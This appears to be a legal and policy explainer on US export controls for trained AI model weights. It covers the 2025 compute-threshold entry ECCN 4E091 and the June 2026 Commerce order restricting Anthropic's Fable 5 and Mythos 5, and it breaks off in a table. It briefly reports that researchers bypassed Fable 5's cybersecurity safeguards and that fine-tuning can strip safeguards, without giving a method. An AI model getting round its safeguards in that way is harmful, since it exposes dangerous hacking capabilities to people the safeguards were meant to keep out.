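# Export controls on trained AI model weights and the uncertainty of licensing

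## What model weights are and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or reach foreign nationals. Governments use them mainly for weapons and for civilian items with military uses, such as advanced computer chips. The United States has twice extended them to artificial intelligence models. In January 2025 it put the trained parameters of the most advanced models on its control list. In June 2026 it ordered one developer, Anthropic, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. It had withdrawn both measures by December 2026, but the law behind them is still in force. Companies that develop, host or buy access to advanced models therefore still have to work out whether the government could require a license for what they do, and whether it would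 grant one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

### Weights, copies and remote access

A trained AI model is largely a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer runs the model on vast quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. When BIS added weights to its export control list in 2025, it set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> (a one followed by 26 zeros) computer operations used in training.

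That expensive training produces a file of weights, which costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards with little money or effort. They cannot rebuild the model from scratch using the weights alone, because that also takes the training code and data. A stolen or exported weights file is therefore more like a working machine than a set of blueprints, and this difference matters in law.

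Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers or with hosts they choose, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Contract terms also do little to control how published weights are used. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license prohibited it.

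With remote access, the customer sends a request over the internet, often through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). The developer's servers run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or turn the whole model off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled both restricted models for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. If its customers had held the weights, turning off its own servers would not have stopped them from using the models. Remote access still lets a customer use whatever the model can do, including anything dangerous, but only for as long as the developer allows it.

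### Which movements count

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines "export" to cover much more than shipping goods abroad.

| Term | Meaning | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, in any manner | A developer in San Francisco uploads weights to a data center in Norway. |
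| Reexport | Sending an item under US control from one foreign country to another | The Norwegian data center forwards the weights to a customer in Chile. |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A Norwegian bank passes its copy of the weights to a Norwegian arms maker. |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A developer in Seattle gives unencrypted weights to an Indian researcher on a work visa. |

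A "release" occurs when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A company that would need permission to transfer software or technology also needs comparable permission to share what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "access information", such as a password or decryption key, if it knows that an unauthorized release will result.

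### The licensing check in four steps

*Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's official guide for exporters, has 29 numbered steps, which can be reduced to four for a firm with an AI model.

An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, is of US origin, or is foreign-made with controlled US content above a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations. Foreign direct product rules extend US control to items made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. Under the rule of this kind that BIS wrote for model weights in 2025, a French company that trained a large enough model in Paris on US-controlled chips would have needed a US license to send the weights to Brazil.

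The EAR does not cover "published" technology and software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting on an open website is enough. The EAR also excludes the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and any information that does not meet its definition of "technology". Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a license depends on the remaining steps.

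Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Exporters normally classify their own items and are responsible if they get it wrong, though they can ask BIS to classify an item for them. Anything subject to the EAR but absent from the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. BIS does not let anyone rely on a classification as a finding that the item is subject to the EAR, so a developer told that its weights are EAR99 still has no ruling on whether the EAR apply.

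An item's destination, user or use can trigger a license requirement. For most listed items, the exporter takes the reason for control from the ECCN and checks the destination on the Country Chart, where an X means that a license is required. EAR99 items are not subject to the chart, but they are subject to the other prohibitions, which cover embargoed countries, people whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has barred from trading, and certain uses. One of these rules, which figured in the 2026 order, requires a license to send any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it is meant for a military-intelligence use or user in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses them by default.

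Under the same rule, BIS can require a license before the company has any such knowledge. It does this by sending a single firm an "is-informed" letter, which states that specified exports need a license because the risk of diversion to such a user is unacceptable. If BIS told a developer in such a letter that it needed a license to send its newest weights to a particular data center in the Gulf, the developer would have to comply even though no published rule mentioned the model. According to Just Security, a legal commentary site, the government does not make these letters public, and they usually concern dealings with specific counterparties. A rival with a similar model may not know that a letter exists.

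A license exception is a published rule that allows a controlled export without an individual license if the exporter meets its conditions. The 2025 rule on weights came with one for companies headquartered in certain allied countries, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*. Exceptions mostly apply to license requirements that come from the control list. They generally don't lift the prohibitions on particular users and uses, and for the military-intelligence rule BIS allows only a narrow exception for certain government shipments. A company that needs a license and doesn't qualify for an exception has to apply for the license.

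### Ireland, California and Japan

A transmission out of the United States is an export, so an American developer that copies the weights of a closed model to a server in Ireland is exporting them, even if it owns the server. Under one exclusion, however, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it throughout and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An encrypted backup in Dublin could qualify, but a server that runs the model for customers would not, because it has to decrypt the weights and the exclusion covers only data that stay encrypted.

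It is much less certain whether the weights are an item that BIS controls at all. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a reference page from a Pentagon agency, defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Weights fit this definition awkwardly because they are needed to run a model but do not explain how to make one. The definition lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, next to blueprints and diagrams, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the word has been there since at least 1996. The law firm also notes that the June 2026 letter did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were the necessary information.

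Whether the weights are subject to the EAR currently makes no practical difference for the Irish server. Even if they are, they are EAR99, and an ordinary EAR99 shipment to Ireland needs no license. The question would matter a great deal if BIS sent a letter under the military-intelligence rule, which covers only items subject to the EAR.

Suppose a Canadian engineer opens the same files at the developer's office in California. Some of the law here is settled. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the deemed export rule does not apply if the engineer has US permanent residence. Otherwise, releasing technology to the engineer counts as an export even if nothing crosses a border. The export is to Canada, or to whichever country most recently gave the engineer citizenship or permanent residence.

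It is unclear whether opening the files releases any technology. A person learns very little from reading billions of numbers but can run the model after copying them. The deemed export rule also covers source code, which people write and read, but expressly excludes object code, which machines execute. If BIS or a court decided that weights resemble object code, giving them to the engineer in California would not be a deemed export, although sending them to the engineer's home in Toronto would still be an export. For a developer with foreign staff, this classification matters more than most of the rest of the EAR. The engineer does not need a license today, though, because weights are not on any control list.

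The last case is a customer in Japan who buys remote access, which is the most common way of selling a closed model. No file moves. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. On that view the developer needs no license, regardless of the ECCN or destination. But the June 2026 letter treated access through an API as a controlled release, so the legal status of remote access is now in dispute and is harder to state with confidence than that of the other two acts.

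A November 2026 rule restricting remote access to chips and servers is easy to confuse with this dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434.) The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It controls the hardware and does not target a Japanese firm that pays for a model's answers.

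### The position in December 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same November rule removed ECCN 4E091 from the control list, effective November 19. The removal changed less in practice than on paper because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework that contained the entry. The text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that BIS never enforced it. No ECCN for model weights now exists. The special foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to weights in that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

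The Commerce Department has also withdrawn its order against Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the withdrawal to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He gave up none of the powers the department had claimed. BIS can still send is-informed letters under the military-intelligence rule, and ECRA still authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which was the other legal ground for the June order. BIS also keeps a temporary class on the control list, the 0Y521 series, for items it has not finished classifying. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on advanced models there once it has settled on technical thresholds. A developer therefore cannot promise customers that a particular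 model will stay free of restrictions, even though its weights are currently on no US control list.

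## Checking a model against a written rule: the 2025 US control on weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, the US control list had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It contained the only test the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published for deciding whether a model's weights need a license, and most of that test is arithmetic. The entry was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and BIS abandoned it before that date. The test is still worth studying because anyone who writes a new control on weights will have to decide again what to measure and what to do about models that anyone can download.

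### Counting operations

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model whose training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more "operations". Parameters meant the model's weights, which are all the values it learns in training. Operations meant the mathematical operations in pre-training (the first long training run) and all later training, including fine-tuning. Collecting and preparing the training data did not count.

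The Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to do the sum with a small example. Take a model with N parameters. To process one piece of training data, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. It then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost

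operations ≈ 6 × N × D

In a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is best read as the number of active parameters, since inactive ones add no operations.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup> gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model with 600 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens comes to 1.44 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is over the threshold.

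A model could also cross the threshold gradually through fine-tuning. A closed model trained with 0.95 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations reaches 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> after 0.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> more, even if the fine-tuning only improves how it writes invoices. A developer near the threshold would have had to keep a running total of operations, and so would a customer that fine-tuned its own copy.

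BIS also had a rule for models trained on text that other models had written. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a small model takes 0.10 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and a third of that training uses unpublished text from a closed model that took 1.20 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The small model's total is then at least 1.30 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest one.

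### Open-weight models and what people build on them

The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of how much computing was used to train them. BIS gave two main reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time. It also judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now, because small research groups and companies could use the models and outsiders could study their dangers. It said the government would keep monitoring those risks.

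A company that trained an open model further and kept the result private had a closed model. BIS let such a model share the exclusion as long as the extra training stayed within the higher of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model. The two limits are equal when the best open model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, so the percentage would have mattered only once open models had passed that threshold. In the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A preamble helps to interpret a regulation but is not part of it, so an exporter should have used the entry's figure of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

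This exclusion could have made a difference only for models built on an open model that had itself taken at least 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A model that fell outside the exclusion still had to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total before the entry applied. A company building on Llama 3.1 405B could therefore have added about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of its own, well over the exclusion's limit, and its model would still have been unlisted.

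The last exemption was for closed models less capable than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The entry therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a set threshold, which was the number needed to match the best open model on a range of common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If that threshold had risen to 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have dropped off the list. BIS added that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved, so this part of the test could only loosen.

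In the preamble, BIS described the carve-out as covering models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the test in the entry compared training operations. A mediocre model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still have been listed, even if a better model trained with fewer operations was free online. To apply the carve-out, a developer had to rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. If neither existed, it had to ask BIS for a classification.

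The table shows how the entry applies to six cases, assuming that matching the best open model takes less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as was probably true in January 2025.

| Model | Training operations (× 10<sup>26</sup>) | Result under ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | Not listed: below the threshold, and published anyway |
| Closed, 600 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.44 | Listed |
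| Closed, with later fine-tuning | 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01 | Listed |
| Open model with a little private training | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 | Not listed: the addition is under 0.25 |
| Open model with more private training | 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 | Listed |
| Small closed model with a third of its training on a larger closed model's text | 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.30 or more | Listed |

### Who needed a license

A license was required to export, reexport or transfer a listed model's weights to any destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS made a single license exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies headquartered in 19 places: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. BIS said it chose places whose governments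 had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to put advanced models to good use.

The exception depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where it received the weights. A company headquartered in a listed country could receive them almost anywhere, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the United States was on the list, an American developer could have used the exception for its own server in Ireland or Brazil. A Swiss company's office in Dublin could not have used it, since Switzerland was not on the list. If a company's ultimate parent was headquartered in another country, that country had to be on the list too.

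The exception also depended on how the recipient stored the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security required the data center to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet staff and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

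Some of the conditions were specific to weights. The recipient had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and cap the rate at which data could leave through every interface. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow and well-tested API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so the API restriction would have applied to almost any useful interface. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet the security conditions.

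Inside the United States, the license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the favored group. The Canadian engineer in California would have needed no license under the entry, and neither would a Chinese colleague, because the exemption depended on the location of the employer's headquarters. A short-term visitor might not have qualified. BIS would have had little reason to write this exemption if it had thought that weights were like object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover. The exemption is therefore some evidence of how BIS would classify weights in future, though it is not a ruling.

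BIS also extended the control to weights produced abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covered a listed model trained outside the United States on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using ones made with US technology. Fine-tuning the model later on uncontrolled hardware did not remove it from control. The French developer in the earlier example would have needed a BIS license to send the weights to a Brazilian buyer, but not to send them to its own secure data center in Brazil.

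BIS told American cloud companies that training a listed model for the US subsidiary of a company from outside the favored group was a warning sign that the weights might go to the foreign parent. The cloud company had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

The rule put no new restrictions on remote access. BIS wrote that it wanted people around the world to keep using the most advanced models through applications and APIs.

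### Where BIS presumed denial

Lawyers who summarized the rule disagreed about how BIS would treat license applications. According to a summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, BIS would presume denial for every application to export listed weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* instead reports a presumption of approval for the favored countries and for companies based there, and a presumption of denial everywhere else.

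The preamble supports both readings because BIS contradicted itself there. On one page, it announced a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, because a single leak could be disastrous and irreversible. On the next page, it announced a presumption of approval for favored destinations and of denial for the rest.

The regulation, in § 742.6(b)(14), fully supports neither. It sets a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the favored group, and no presumption for anyone else. The difference matters most when a company is located inside the favored group but headquartered outside it, or the reverse.

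| End user | Preamble's version by destination | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company in Brazil | Denial | Denial |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Approval | Denial |
| Japanese company's office in China | Denial | No presumption |
| Japanese company in Japan without the required security | Approval | No presumption |

The regulation governs, so the right-hand column is correct. Reviewers could still have refused the application for the Japanese company's office in China on its merits, and the rules on military and intelligence users in China applied regardless. The paragraph on foreign-made weights was drafted even more loosely. It referred readers to the review policy for chips, apparently by mistake, since BIS wrote in the preamble that the policy was the same as for other listed weights.

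### Compute as a stand-in for capability

BIS wanted to control capable models and used the number of training operations as a measurable stand-in for capability. It cited research on how models improve with scale, called the amount of computation ("compute") a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and noted a general consensus that more compute goes with better results for a given model design. Compute is also practical because developers fix a compute budget before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether the finished model will be on the list. A benchmark can't tell them this in advance because it needs a model to test.

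BIS chose 10<sup>26</sup> for two further reasons. Models below that level were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers had their own, so BIS thought it was too late to control them. Government experts also expected the next generation, at 10<sup>26</sup> and above, to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

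The most serious objection is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute over time. If better methods halve the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and is no longer controlled, though it is just as capable. BIS itself supplied some of the evidence for this when it attributed closed models' lead over open ones to private advances in algorithms that got more capability out of the same computing resources.

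BIS wanted both to protect the American lead and to keep models from helping someone make a biological weapon, and a fixed compute threshold could not serve both aims for long. A defender of the threshold can answer that BIS was only trying to control the frontier, since it considered controls on models behind the frontier ineffective. By the time a capability takes little compute to train, foreign developers probably have it too. This is a good defence of the threshold as a way to protect the American lead, but a poor one where biological weapons are concerned, because a model that can help make them is still dangerous after better models appear.

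Distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, raises a related difficulty because the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The rule on data from other models addressed this directly. It would have worked fairly well for a developer distilling its own models, since the developer would know how many operations went into each, but badly against an outsider who collected answers through an API. The outsider would not know the larger model's operation count, BIS would have struggled to find out what the outsider had done, and the rule did not restrict API access. A developer could also have avoided the rule by keeping each source of such data below ten percent.

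Finally, a model can do better on hard problems if it works for longer on each answer. That extra computation happens during use, so it did not count toward the threshold, and two models with the same training total might differ a good deal in what they can do. The rule partly addressed this gap by counting the additional training that teaches a model to reason at length. Anyone who obtains the weights also needs enough computing power to run them for long stretches. The rule's controls on chips would have made that harder for some buyers to get, but would not have much hindered a well-equipped foreign government.

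Compute looks defensible as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. But ECCN 4E091 used it as the whole test for most closed models. That test would have needed frequent revision, and the only adjustment built into the entry was to raise the threshold.

### Non-enforcement and removal

Industry and US allies protested the rule, and the new administration dropped it in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule, including the license requirements due to start on May 15. BIS also said it would publish a formal rescission and, at some later point, a replacement.

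The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Until then ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, and a company exporting listed weights could rely only on a statement of enforcement policy, which BIS could have withdrawn without amending the regulations. A careful developer therefore had reason to keep counting training operations and recording how it classified each model.

The scope of the statement was also unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes the guidance BIS eventually issued for chips. Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. No earlier control covered weights, so the same reasoning suggests that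 BIS had suspended the entire weights requirement. But BIS described its policy as covering only transactions that did not involve companies headquartered in those places. In this period, an American developer could send weights to a Canadian bank with fairly little legal risk, but not to a Chinese company.

The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but the department relied on other powers.

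The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026, together with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not publish a new test for weights. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the rule that survived, both about chips. One is a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets exporters send chips and related technology to private companies that develop, make or store them, provided that neither the companies nor the final customers are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement for chips with its earlier, narrower set of countries, plus five where it saw a high risk of diversion. It also introduced limits on remote access to chips.

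## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Unlike ECCN 4E091, the order against Anthropic set no threshold that a developer could check in advance, and it appeared in no published rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it as a letter to Anthropic three days after the company released the models.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic rates it better than every other model, and all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company therefore offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that use the model to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public.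 Smaller AI systems screened its conversations for risky cybersecurity requests and passed those to an older, weaker model.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials about the release several times beforehand and that they had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment.

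Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

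The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

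Some later accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, describe the 90 minutes as Anthropic's deadline for complying with the letter. In Axios's chronology, the deadline applied to the earlier telephone request. The license requirement took effect as soon as the letter arrived, so Anthropic had no time to prepare for it.

### What the letter required

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the requirement as applying "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

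The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a company in London, a tourist in Chicago and Anthropic's engineers on work visas. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national", which is slightly too broad because that phrase includes permanent residents.

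HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online portal and had to mention the letter in its application. Lutnick set no end date, so the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

Lutnick cited the military-intelligence rule and the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies as his authority. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second power before. Lawyers dispute whether either one covers remote use of a model. Lutnick warned in the letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made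 possible. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16; the department had not released it.

### Why Americans lost access too

A US citizen in Ohio needed no license to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Business accounts were harder still, because an American company may have foreign staff. One such customer, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and later sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown.

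Each mistake could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees whether or not they worked with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that even a narrower control covering only the weights might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

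### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case in a June 13 post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. A senior official was harsher in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complaining that the company's response had damaged the government's trust in it. On this account, the order was partly a response to Anthropic's behavior.

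A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked, and told them the problem was minor. It could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, and the one it eventually made was ready by the end of June.

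Anthropic's main argument was that the bypass had opened up only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution. When the company repeated the tests in Amazon's report, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

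If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it tested only the examples in one report. The tests do not rule out a wider bypass, and Anthropic itself thought it likely that somebody would eventually find one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could get around. Many security experts believe that every current model can be bypassed in some way, which would mean that no developer could have met that standard.

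The government was also worried about who was using the models, and some of these worries predated Fable 5. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access, and officials did not impose controls at that point. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the June 9 release.

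Given this history, it is likely that Amazon's report prompted the order but was not its only cause. The diversion risk that Lutnick cited also matches this history better than it matches a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence that anything had reached China is thin. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China.

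### Suspicions of a political motive

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic is contesting the label in court.

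Several people therefore suspected that the export order was a punishment. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 14 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted on X that his department had expelled Anthropic three months earlier, and added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Sacks had previously accused the company of being "woke". The order also applied only to Anthropic, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

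Sacks replied that anyone who linked the order to the earlier disputes was wrong. An administration official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration before release.

The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. Hegseth's post shows that a cabinet member welcomed the order, but the Commerce Department issued it. The government's concern also extended beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model two weeks later at the administration's request. But Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request, and the official's explanation depends on a model comparison that the government did not publish. Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, told Breaking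 Defense (2026) that both sides might use the order in the supply-chain lawsuits, the government as a sign that Anthropic is risky and Anthropic as a sign that the government is singling it out.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington within two days of the order and met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Those talks stalled, but the two sides stayed in contact. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei's hands-off role reduced the friction, while co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

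Lutnick wrote to Brown on June 26 that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organizations at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

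Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after shutting it down. The table shows which models Anthropic needed a license to provide under each letter, assuming the government is right that access to a model counts as an export.

| User | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident in Ohio | Neither (but Anthropic had cut off everyone) | Neither | Neither |
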